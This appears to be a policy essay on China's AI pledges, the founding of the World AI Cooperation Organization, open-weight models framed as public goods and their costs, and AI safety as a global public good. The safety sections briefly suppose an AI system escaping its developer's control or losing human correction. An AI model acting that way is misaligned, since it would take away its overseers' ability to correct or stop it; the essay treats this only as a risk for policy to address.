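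Xi made three promises in Shanghai for the next five years. China would offer developing countries 5,000 opportunities in training and seminar programmes. It would develop AI application centres with six organizations: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and regional bodies for South-East Asia, the Arab states, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean. It would also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a weather-warning system that relies on AI.

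| What China promised | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can China keep others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 training and seminar places | Yes; each place is for one person | Yes | Private good, given away |
| Application centres with six organizations | Yes for staff and equipment; no for anything they publish | Yes, except from what they publish | Mostly private and club goods |
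| MAZU for 30 countries | Hardly for the software; no for a broadcast warning | From the system, yes; from a broadcast warning, no | Club good that produces local public goods |

The 5,000 training places, spread over five years, come to 1,000 a year, or about eight a year for each of some 130 developing countries. Eight trained officials can make a real difference in a small ministry, especially if they go home and teach their colleagues, since knowledge is non-rival even though training places are rival. They would make little difference in a country of 200 million people. China also chooses the curriculum and presumably the software trainees practise on.

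MAZU comes closest to a public good. When a weather office broadcasts a flood warning, everyone in the valley can act on it, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for anyone else. In 2020 Guterres used a similar example, an outbreak warning, to explain how AI could help produce digital public goods. But a flood warning in one valley does little for people in another country, so the good is local rather than global. China also decides which governments receive the system, and the 30 that do are fewer than a sixth of the UN's members.

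The long-term benefit to recipients depends on details that Xi didn't give. The pledge would let countries "use" MAZU, which could mean running the software on their own machines with their own data or connecting to Chinese servers. A weather office that runs the software itself keeps the system whatever happens to its country's relations with China, but if the software needs Chinese servers, China can switch it off.

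The regional centres are the hardest to classify because nobody outside the negotiations knows what they will do. Judging by their name, they may help apply AI in farming, medicine or industry. A centre could publish a crop-disease model that anyone can download, which would be a public good. It could also lend computing time to selected partners, which would be a private good with several claimants. China belongs to two of the six partner organizations, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, so it will be on both sides of the agreements with them.

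The pledges still have some value. They fit Musgrave's idea of merit wants and resemble the "floor" that the UN advisory body wanted to put under the AI divide. But the advisory body estimated the yearly cost of its programme, while Xi attached no budget to his pledges. He encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in general terms and left the release of models to Chinese companies. China therefore made no formal promise to publish any particular model, although published models are the good that most easily passes the economists' tests.

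### Loss of control and national security

Xi said more about safety than Chinese leaders usually do. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control. Near the end, he called for constantly refining measures to "forestall loss of control". AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to describe a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop a system.

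Between those two passages, Xi asked countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. This continues the 2023 complaint about barriers. American officials justify limits on chip sales on national security grounds, and Xi answers that they have stretched the idea to cover commercial rivalry.

Xi's objection would be stronger if he had said how to recognise an overstretched claim of national security. A government that stops a company from publishing a model that can help people break into power stations protects its own citizens and everyone else's, because the model would have spread everywhere. But a government could also cite national security when it forbids the sale of ordinary office software to a rival. China may soon need to distinguish between such cases itself. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute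 for China Studies mentions media reports that Beijing could restrict access to Chinese open-source models.

The specialists in DigiChina's forum disagree about how much to read into the safety passages. Arcesati says the speech was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically about AI. In January he had raised the same worry about future technologies in general at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body. But she cautions that "controllable" has been a standard word in Chinese AI policy for years and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested to her a broad concern with preserving human judgment and power, more than the fear of superintelligent machines, which dominates Western debates.

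Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". Chinese leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks on AI, often in a single catch-all reference. Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai and had discussed it at some length a few days earlier at a national science conference. Lu attributes the shift to China's models becoming good enough for the subject to matter. When they lagged behind, officials regarded the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulated applications instead. A country that wants to lead also has to address the concerns of its audience abroad, and more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state had signed a call for binding limits on AI the year before.

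Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects the result to be more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. She also thinks the speech shows that Beijing isn't ready to give up open source, even though frontier models are expensive to train and riskier to publish as they improve.

Arcesati and Lu disagree less than they seem to. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. Arcesati asks whether speeches like this one will lead to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry. There is a small reason for caution in the official record. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's long summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), repeats the sentence on national security almost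 word for word but omits the one on loss of control. Any summary leaves something out, and this one keeps the demand for human control, but ministry officials evidently didn't consider loss of control one of the speech's main points.

Much of the discussion elsewhere at the conference was about more ordinary kinds of control. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended smaller sessions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Speakers asked whether an agent should have legal liability, whether a humanoid robot should carry an identity number from manufacture to disposal, and which technical standards should apply when agents from different countries deal with each other. An international organization could help settle the last question.

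### Founding the organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and that any willing government could join. Vladimir Putin backed the proposal in talks with Xi Jinping in February 2026.

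Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered there. Its members are to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The RCC, which coordinates communications policy among post-Soviet states, also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an objective in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). It gives the organization's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work with one another, and supporting an open-source ecosystem.

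These are the functions of a standards body and a development agency. Xinhua and RCC both list safety among the aims, but neither mentions any power to inspect a laboratory or stop a release. They also don't say how members will vote or how much each will contribute. If China pays most of the budget, it can influence the programme under any voting rule. But if members vote by simple majority, China could lose a vote on a standard that its own companies dislike.

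The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, drawing on Reuters, names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries among the signatories. Others include Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Egypt and Qatar. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) then reported that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. This brought the total to 37, and by November China counted 38.

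Signing a treaty usually commits a government only to consider joining, and the treaty binds it once its own authorities have approved the text. The standing committee of China's parliament ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision, which Beijing Daily reprints in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China had been the first to ratify. In *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a Xinhua report of his press conference, 曹 and 孙 (2026) quote him as saying that China would keep working to bring the organization into operation. It would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for countries of the Global South.

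Russia followed when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement, as Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November. The Russian Foreign Ministry then had to notify China, which keeps the official copy of the treaty and records who has joined.

It is uncertain when the agreement takes effect. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may conflate the two. Multilateral treaties commonly take effect only after a set number of parties have ratified them, and China had become the first to ratify this one less than three weeks earlier. The figure of 38 founding members is therefore best read as a count of signatures.

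It is also a modest number, about a fifth of the UN's membership. In February 2026, 117 governments voted for the UN's scientific panel on AI. Voting for a panel commits a government to less than joining a treaty organization does, so the comparison is a little unfair to WAICO, but it shows that many governments that want international work on AI have not signed up to China's version. Schaefer says she won't believe the organization is gaining traction until a broader range of countries joins.

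WAICO also differs from the institution China supported in 2023, which was to come out of discussions within the UN and "govern" AI. WAICO is independent and has "cooperation" in its name. Guterres nonetheless attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. He told the conference that every nation needs a seat at the table. His support makes it harder to describe WAICO as a rival to the UN, though governments now have two forums for the same issues. If they agree on a standard in Shanghai, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI may have less to discuss.

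### A public good or a club good

An organization that only members can use is a club. Ma's offer to admit any willing government doesn't change that, just as a cinema's willingness to sell anyone a ticket doesn't make its films a public good. Joining WAICO also carries political risk, since a government that depends on American chips or military protection might worry about how Washington would react.

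However, countries outside the club could also use what the organization produces. A technical standard is non-rival, and if the members publish it, companies in non-member countries can follow it too. The members would have good reason to give it away, because a standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The same is true of open-source software. If WAICO mostly wrote free standards and maintained free software, it would be a club that supplied public goods.

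Services, training and computing time, by contrast, are scarce, and a government that joined WAICO to get them would want members to have priority. WAICO's budget will be better evidence of whether it supplies a public good than the preamble to its agreement, because the budget will show how it divides its money between the two kinds of work.

Influence over the standards is also reserved for members, and it may be the most valuable benefit of membership. Suppose the members agree on a format that AI agents must use to identify themselves. Everyone can read the format, but a company whose engineers helped draft it starts with a product that already complies, while its competitors have to redesign theirs. In Kaul and colleagues' terms, such a standard would be public in consumption but much less public in decision-making. WAICO does give governments that had no part in the seven initiatives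 outside the UN a way to take part in decisions. It still excludes non-members, which currently include the United States, home to several of the leading AI companies.

That absence limits what WAICO could do for safety. Common testing rules would also protect non-members, since preventing accidents benefits everyone. But rules that leave out some of the most capable developers leave a gap, as in Hirshleifer's example of the sea wall. A WAICO standard that bound China's own laboratories would still be worth having, because they are a large part of what such rules need to cover. Nothing in the reported functions suggests that members have agreed to such a standard.

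The American-led counterpart is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 with partners including Japan and South Korea. Its members cooperate on the supplies that AI depends on, from minerals to chips and data centres, and try to rely less on countries they consider a risk, especially China. Pax Silica is deliberately a club, close to what China meant by "exclusive groups" in 2023. Its members' bargaining strength comes from rival and excludable goods, such as chip-making machines, while China's has come more from training, standards and free software, which are cheaper to share and harder to take back. A country without its own chips might well want to belong to both.

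### Dependence and the members' reasons

Schaefer takes WAICO to show that China wants to compete with the United States over the rules for AI and to draw developing countries onto its "AI stack". The stack is the set of chips, data centres, models and applications that work together, ideally from suppliers in one country. She thinks the popularity of Chinese open-source tools gives China a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make the world depend on it, especially while cheap and open American alternatives are lacking.

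Dependence could build up without anyone being forced into it. Suppose a health ministry official takes a course in China and learns on Chinese software. The regional centre then helps the ministry build a diagnostic tool with a Chinese model, and a WAICO standard sets the format for patient data. Each step is useful in itself. Five years later, switching suppliers would mean retraining staff and converting records, so the ministry stays even if the price has gone up. This illustrates Long and Woolley's worry that when great powers supply "public" goods, recipients get them on the supplier's terms.

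Open-weight models make the outcome less certain. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep running it after a dispute with Beijing, which it couldn't do with a subscription, but it would still want updates, repairs and chips. Schaefer herself says China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organizations have not been very successful, although she finds this offer more attractive than most.

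Members give different reasons for joining. Kazakhstan's minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, said in Profit.kz's *Казахстан стал одним из учредителей Всемирной организации по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* that AI is becoming basic infrastructure, as electricity and the internet did. He said states now compete for talent, computing power, data and the chance to help write international rules. He listed what Kazakhstan already has, including a supercomputer, national language models and a data centre project of up to one gigawatt. The Kazakh government also hopes membership will attract investment.

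Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko as saying that Russia is one of the few countries with its own large language models. He expected membership to help promote Russian products in foreign markets. He also said Russia wants transparent rules on "extraterritorial" technologies, by which he seems to have meant technologies that operate across borders under another country's control. Such rules could apply to Chinese services as well as American ones.

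These reasons count against the idea that members are joining only to become China's customers. Kazakhstan wants to help write the rules and Russia wants a share of the market, and both aims could bring them into conflict with Chinese companies. But ministers rarely announce that their country is about to become dependent on a neighbour, so their press statements would look much the same if Schaefer were right. Kazakhstan and Russia are also poor guides to why other members joined, because they have their own AI models, while Togo and Sudan have far less to bargain with.

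A poor country that turns down Chinese help often has to depend on someone else. Its ministries may have to rent an American model by the month from a company that can also raise its price or close the account. Having a second supplier gives them bargaining power. Costigan makes a related point about Xi's speech. Washington may dismiss his lines about respecting every culture, but they probably carry more weight in countries without a frontier laboratory, which is most of the world, because leaders there fear being left out of an economy built on AI.

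Costigan doubts that China will keep its promises of equality when they conflict with its own policy. Her example is Taiwan, where developers are building a language model on local government data, the languages of the island's ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, partly to avoid relying on Chinese models. The project fits the call in Xi's speech for AI not to erode cultural diversity, but she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting it. A request from a WAICO member for help building its own model, so that it no longer needed China's, would be an easier test of the same promise.

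## Open-weight models offered as a public good

Xi's pledges in Shanghai left the release of models to Chinese companies, and Chinese officials and newspapers now present those releases as a benefit to the world. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others post the weights of powerful models online, where anyone can download them for free. *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from OpenUK, a British group that promotes open technology, describes open models as mostly corporate, while individuals and volunteers build much of the software around them.

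Published weights are non-rival and non-excludable, the two criteria economists use to define a public good. What a poor country can do with them depends on what the company leaves out of the release and on the cost of running the model.

### What a release contains

The weights of a language model are the billions of numbers, or parameters, that its developer adjusted until the model became good at predicting the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. In an open-weight release, the developer uploads the weights, usually to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with a description of how they fit together and enough code to run them. People who download the model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples to produce an altered model, called a derivative. A land registry might fine-tune a general model to teach it the vocabulary of its deeds.

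The developer usually keeps the training data, along with much of the code used to clean it and train the model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, notes that most of the models it describes as "open" are open only in this narrow sense. Outsiders can test how such a model behaves, but they can't look up what it learned from or rebuild it. Companies guard their data partly as a trade secret. They may also have no right to republish it, since a model can learn from millions of books and web pages that other people own.

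Licences set further limits. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission, which affected few firms besides Meta's largest rivals. Some other licences forbid particular uses, such as surveillance, though a private user can easily ignore them.

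Open-weight releases do not include the computing power needed to use the models. *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes users of permissively licensed weights as paying only for computing, but for large models computing is most of the expense.

### Who calls open models a shared good

On 7 July 2026 the Chinese government held a panel in Geneva at AI for Good, a United Nations summit. Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026) quotes Yu Xiaohui, president of a Chinese government think tank, saying open source is "good for all countries and all groups and all people". Semafor's reporter took the implicit pitch to be that the best American models can be restrictive and expensive, while open ones can help lower-income countries develop. Officials from Russia, Pakistan, Zambia and the Maldives also spoke, and several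 speakers said that a few rich nations should not keep the benefits of AI to themselves.

Two days later, a body under the China Association for Science and Technology helped run a side event whose title included "open source for good". *“网智融合，开源向善”边会呼吁AI普惠向善发展* (王, 2026) reports that experts there called for worldwide cooperation to make AI benefit everyone. The timing helped China's pitch. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that the G7 had been discussing access to American models for "trusted partners" three weeks earlier, and most governments could not assume they would be included.

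Chinese state newspapers went further than the officials. Global Times' *WAIC highlights China's practical AI solutions, growing role in Global South cooperation* (2026) describes tailored applications and China's open-source foundation models as "inclusive public goods" for the Global South. China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), an opinion article, argues that open weights will keep AI from remaining under the control of corporate tech giants. Alibaba, which publishes the most widely used open models, is itself one. Its releases reduce the control of companies that sell closed models, but Alibaba still decides what to release.

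Western advocates make similar claims in different words. Open Future's *Democratizing AI* (2024) treats open-source AI as a digital public good that can speed progress towards the UN's development goals. Meta and the Indian company Factly put on an event called "Commons for the Global South" at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to the programme in OpenUK's *AI Impact Summit 2026 AI Openness Report* (2026). A commons in the usual sense has users who share in making its rules, but people who download Llama have no comparable say over the next version. OpenUK gave a more cautious title, *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026), to its collection of essays for the third anniversary of Llama 2.

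European governments tend to talk about independence. At a UN open-source meeting in June 2026, a speaker from Germany's technology agency called open weights essential for "sovereignty, flexibility, and trust", according to an attendee's notes in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *United Nations Open Source X AI Week* (2026). He also offered other countries SOPHIE, a model the German government had developed.

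The nonprofit Public AI wants AI to be public infrastructure, like highways or water, and its entry in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public AI Inference Utility* suggests "a BBC for AI". Publishing a model's weights doesn't give people the computers to run it, and Public AI's service addresses that gap. Since September 2025, it has given people outside Switzerland access to Apertus, an open-source model from the Swiss AI Initiative, on machines they don't have to run themselves, as Public AI's *International Access to Swiss AI's Apertus Language Model Now Available* (2025) announced. Capacity is limited, but a village school with one old laptop would still get more use out of this service than out of the downloadable weights.

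### The Digital Public Goods Alliance's standard

The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body founded in 2019, keeps a registry of digital public goods and checks each against a standard with nine indicators. It began accepting AI systems in May 2025. *AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025), by the Alliance's chief technology officer, sets out which parts of an AI system a developer must publish for it to qualify.

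| Part of the system | Typical open-weight release | What the Alliance requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Published, on terms that meet the Open Source Definition |
| Architecture and code to run the model | Usually published | Published under an approved open-source licence |
| Code to prepare data, train and test | Often withheld, at least in part | Published under an approved open-source licence |
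| Data for training, validation and testing | Usually withheld | Published under an open licence |
| Account of data sources, limits and risks | Varies | Required, including tests for bias and steps against harm |
| Computing power | Not included | Not required |

The leading open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and Meta's Llama, cannot meet the standard because they are released without their full training data, which the row on training data requires. An official who promotes them as digital public goods overstates their status.

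Official sources disagree about how many AI systems have met the standard for digital public goods. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the study that the UN announced in June 2026, reports that "very few" meet it. In a foreword to the study, the rector of United Nations University says that "not a single AI system" has formal recognition. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed three AI systems among its 243 goods in July 2026. The registry is the best evidence of these sources because the Alliance records its approvals there. Even so, three is a small number for a category that Guterres announced in 2020.

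The Alliance deliberately set this high standard. *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* (Gimpel and Mirón Torres, 2026) argues that without open data, a system's relevance to development, its independence from any one platform and the promise to do no harm would lose their meaning. The Stinckwich study recommends treating openness as a matter of degree, with controlled access to sensitive data, but Gimpel and Mirón Torres reply that an AI system either is a digital public good or isn't.

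Publishing the scans used to train a model that finds tuberculosis in chest X-rays could violate patients' privacy, which the standard also protects. If the developer withholds the scans, the model fails the data requirement. Gimpel and Mirón Torres accept that some useful systems fail for this reason, and the Alliance is reviewing the rule. Whether the rule is right depends on what a country wants from openness. A country needs the data if it wants to rebuild the model without the original developer, but for a clinic checking whether the model works on its own patients, honest documentation and a local trial matter more than the scans.

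The Alliance requires developers to show that a system does no harm "by design", but its licence requirement seems to prevent them from using the licence to forbid harmful uses. The Open Source Definition doesn't let a licence exclude any field of activity, so a developer who forbids the use of a model for surveillance would seem to fail the Alliance's test. Stinckwich and colleagues think licensing alone could never prevent such harm, because many harms arise when someone adapts or deploys a model long after its release. They would rather have continued testing and a way for injured people to seek redress, which raises the question of who would test a downloaded model.

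Open data has costs for its suppliers too. In July 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance published advice from maintainers of Wikipedia, Open Food Facts and other open projects, whose pages are copied by automated programs to train AI. The copying uses server capacity that volunteer projects have to pay for. If the maintainers respond with paywalls or blocks, one of the sources of AI training data will become less public.

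In October 2026 the Alliance launched a collection of digital public goods for AI. It named among its partners Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, and Current AI, which funds public-interest AI. The first entries included language datasets, safety tools and a platform for comparing models. These can be used to build and check small local systems, and they fit the UN definition much better than a giant chatbot does.

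### What the adoption figures measure

Open-weight models have spread. Luong reports that by March 2026 developers had posted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, more than for any other model family. She also ranks Qwen as the most downloaded family on the site.

A derivative model is good evidence that someone with technical skill found the original useful. But a count of derivatives includes both a student's abandoned project and a system that a hospital uses every day. Download counts are also hard to interpret, because one engineer's automated script may fetch the same file hundreds of times, while a company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Neither count shows where users live, so neither can establish that open models have reached the poor countries that officials say the models will help.

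The evidence on price is firmer. Luong reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (words or parts of words), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Both scored 47 on an index of general ability compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The prices are averages weighted at three input tokens per output token. They cover only one month, and models with equal scores on a general index may not perform equally well in, say, Amharic. Luong also notes that Beijing subsidises access to models and that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, which may explain part of the gap. A buyer in Nairobi still benefits from the low price, but it could rise if Beijing ended the subsidy.

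Good evidence of the use of open-weight models in developing countries is scarce. A pilot study that the Alliance published in November 2026 shows what such evidence would look like, though it covers ordinary software. Researchers combined desk research, consultation with the products' owners and independent checks to trace where governments had deployed 18 digital public goods. They found 244 active deployments in 103 countries, about three-quarters of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Nearly 40 per cent were still pilots or under construction. The researchers warn that a deployment count doesn't measure benefit, and that governments have no duty to disclose what they have installed.

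These results support part of the case for open models, because they show that many poor countries adopt free software when it suits their needs. They don't settle it, because a leading language model, unlike a program that records births, can't run on an ordinary server. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found Chinese open-weight models in wide use around the world and advised policymakers to study real deployments in detail before acting, which is sensible whether they want to promote the models or restrict them.

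Chinese reports offer individual cases, such as MAZU, the weather-warning system from Xi's pledges, which Global Times cites as a product that China is developing as an international public good. In July 2026 China gave Djibouti an upgraded version that narrows the forecast grid from nine kilometres to three. It comes with a terminal that has its own chip and forecasting model, so at least part of the system may be able to run without Chinese servers. Djibouti expected to start using it by the end of the year. The gift is useful partly because it includes hardware, which an open-weight release does not.

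### What it costs to run a free model

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Moonshot's Kimi K2, needs 2.8 terabytes of memory for its weights if each parameter takes up one byte. A common type of AI chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 35 chips. Servers usually contain eight chips each, so a ministry would need five servers to run the model. The spare memory on their 40 chips would hold the conversations in progress.

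If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the ministry would pay 40 × $2 × 8,760 hours, or $700,800, to run forty chips all year, excluding engineers' salaries.

Suppose the ministry uses the model to summarise 10,000 documents a day, with 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output for each, or 20 million tokens in total. If an outside company ran the same model at Kimi K2.5's price of $1.20 per million tokens, the ministry would pay $24 a day, or $8,760 a year. Running its own copy would cost 80 times as much. A company would probably charge more for a model this large, but even at five times the price the ministry would save over 90 per cent by using the company. The company can charge so little because many customers share its chips, while the ministry's own chips would sit idle for most of the day.

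Engineers can cut the requirement to 18 chips by storing each parameter in half a byte, with some loss of accuracy. Many large models also use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model processes each token. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time. This reduces calculation, and therefore electricity and time, but saves hardly any memory, because the whole model has to stay loaded in case the next token needs a different part.

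Smaller models are a cheaper option. DeepSeek trained a set of them to imitate R1's reasoning, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, fits on an ordinary laptop. Gimpel and Mirón Torres favour small models built for particular tasks, which local staff can inspect and afford. A small model that sorts patients' messages in the local language may help a clinic more than a better-known model it can only rent. But the small model is not a frontier model, and advocates who quote a leading model's test scores should not imply that a model running on a laptop will match them.

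### Why companies give weights away

Training these models costs millions of dollars, so a company that publishes one must expect some return. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption leads outside developers to improve and adapt the models, and the improvements attract more users. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and a developer who builds on Qwen may later rent Alibaba's machines to run it. Global Times' *WAIC wraps up with $3.01 billion in expected deals* (2026) reports that Yan Yijun, a vice president of the Chinese developer MiniMax, told reporters that open competition makes models stronger and cheaper.

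Publication also helps with recruitment, since researchers like outsiders to see their work. Rivals learn from it too. Stanford HAI recounts that many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's Llama and soon no longer needed it. This learning benefits the public and is the best argument for calling weights a shared good, though Meta's shareholders might reasonably question the return on their investment.

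In Luong's second loop, cheap open models make it easier for Chinese manufacturers to put AI into robots, production lines and warehouses. The machines generate data about the physical world that developers can't collect from the web but can use to train better models. She thinks this could give China an advantage that American limits on chip sales would do little to prevent. But a factory that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to share anything with the company that trained it. Much of the gain would go to Chinese industry as a whole, while that company bore the cost.

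That gives the state a reason to help pay. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. She leaves open whether Chinese companies chose openness or were driven to it by a shortage of chips. The question matters for the future supply of open models because a company that publishes its weights for lack of chips to serve millions of customers may stop once it has them.

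The supply might also stop for other reasons. Stanford HAI considers the long-term prospects of companies that give models away uncertain, and sees no guarantee that the Chinese government will keep supporting them. MiniMax raised $619 million by listing in Hong Kong, and its new shareholders will expect profits. As a company's models improve, it also gives up more revenue by publishing them, because it could sell a model that matches the best commercial models. In late 2025 there were reports that Meta, which had done more than any other American company to popularise open weights, might keep its next flagship model closed. Baidu, by contrast, moved from closed models to publishing some of its best ones.

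Each release is a private decision. A company cannot recall a model whose weights it has released, but it has not promised to add to this stock of public goods and can keep its next model closed. Public funding would make the supply less dependent on one company's strategy, and the Swiss project behind Apertus is an attempt at this. But governments also cut budgets, and a publicly funded laboratory has to compete for chips with companies that spend far more.

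### Whether open weights reduce dependence

Advocates of open weights, including the German official in New York, say these models free countries from foreign suppliers. But Stinckwich and colleagues conclude that without shared computing power, local people who can test the models and someone to maintain them, openness "can reproduce rather than reduce dependency". Their evidence comes from interviews, documents and a survey of 37 people, so the conclusion is informed opinion rather than a measurement. The cost example also suggests that dependency would continue, since most ministries would sensibly rent the model from someone else.

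Even a ministry that pays a company to run a model for it benefits from open weights. When a developer keeps its model closed, customers can get it only from that developer or from companies it has approved. With an open-weight model under a permissive licence, any company with enough chips can offer the same model. If one raises its price or closes the ministry's account, the ministry can move to another without retraining staff on a different model. The ministry still depends on companies that own chips, but it can choose among them, and competition holds down the price. This benefit would shrink if a few companies in one country owned most of the suitable machines, or if governments began restricting whom those companies could serve.

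A ministry with its own copy of a model is safer from a sudden cut-off, but the copy will become outdated if no one updates it. In three years it will still translate a leaflet, but it will lack information about a drug approved in the meantime unless someone supplies it, and other countries may be using much better models. The ministry can fine-tune its copy or connect it to current documents if it has people who know how. It can also use those years to look for another supplier, whereas a customer of a closed service might have only days.

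That protection exists only if the ministry has prepared for it. If a government uses an open model through a foreign company's website and the service stops, it may find that nobody has downloaded the weights and that no local machine is large enough to run them. For a few thousand dollars, it could have kept a copy on ordinary disks and trained its staff on a smaller model that runs on computers it already owns.

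## The argument that safety is the public good

A ministry with its own copy of a model is partly protected from its supplier, but not from a stranger who uses the same model, or a stronger one, to break into its computers. The safety framing starts from this risk. Blomquist and colleagues developed the argument at length in March 2025. The 16 authors included researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They noted that not every author agreed with every point, and they ended with research questions rather than a policy proposal.

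### From shared danger to a public good

They use "AI safety" to mean measures against "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences from AI systems". These harms range from biased decisions and leaks of private data to threats to human agency and the stability of society. This definition is broader than the argument needs. If a bank's lending software discriminates, it harms the bank's own applicants, and the bank's country can deal with it. The case for calling safety a *global* public good rests mostly on dangers that could harm people anywhere, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

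Preventing such a failure passes both tests for a public good, since it protects people even in countries that did nothing to help. The paper compares safety in this respect to a stable climate or a low risk of world war.

They distinguish this good from the resources used to produce it. When one laboratory hires a safety researcher, others can't employ her, but her findings are easier to share. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, is one example. They expect its results to influence the whole field eventually, even where intellectual property rights cause delays, because researchers in the field tend to publish openly.

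That expectation depends on a custom, which can change. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging app maker Signal on the documents that leading developers publish with their models. He said these documents contained less information than they had three or four years earlier.

### Why companies and states supply too little

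Developers pay for safety, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a test costs a company $10 million and prevents $100 million in expected damage worldwide. The company's home country would have borne $20 million of that damage, including $2 million borne by the company itself. The company would lose $8 million by running the test, so it has no commercial reason to. Its government could pay for the test and leave the country $10 million better off, even if no other country contributed.

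The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if one member has enough at stake to pay for a public good alone. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may supply some AI safety this way, for their own reasons. But if the test cost $30 million, neither the company nor its government would gain by paying for it, although the world as a whole would be $70 million better off.

Rivalry between states makes the shortage worse. A government that slows its laboratories for testing may fear that a competitor will use the same months to build cyberweapons or win customers. Both countries would be safer if both tested, but each may do better by racing, whatever the other does. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, gives much the same explanation in a set of lecture slides. He also blames powerful lobbies, slow legislatures and governments' unwillingness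 to trade sovereignty for lower risk.

Companies will supply some safety on their own. In May 2026, Josephine Teo called safety part of Singapore's "value proposition", because businesses prefer to build on systems they trust (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, 2026). Customers will pay for software that doesn't leak their data, but they have less reason to pay extra for software that terrorists can't use against other people. Governments would have to require or fund that protection.

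### What the authors concede

Making safety everybody's responsibility can reduce the pressure on the main developers. Most of the risk may come from a handful of countries, and Blomquist and colleagues worry that the public-good framing would weaken the moral demand that those countries and their companies act. They add that a company might invest less in safety research if it had to share the results.

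Safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more powerful. Incident-response plans and shutdown mechanisms make a system safer without making it more capable, but work on reliability does both. A method that keeps an AI agent from making mistakes over a long task also makes the agent more useful, including to hackers. This overlap has been called the "safety-capability paradox". It also lets developers engage in "safety-washing", or describing ordinary product improvements as safety work.

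They suggest that one way around the problem is to share sensitive advances through trusted intermediaries or to disclose only parts of them. Someone then has to decide whom to trust, and the knowledge becomes a club good.

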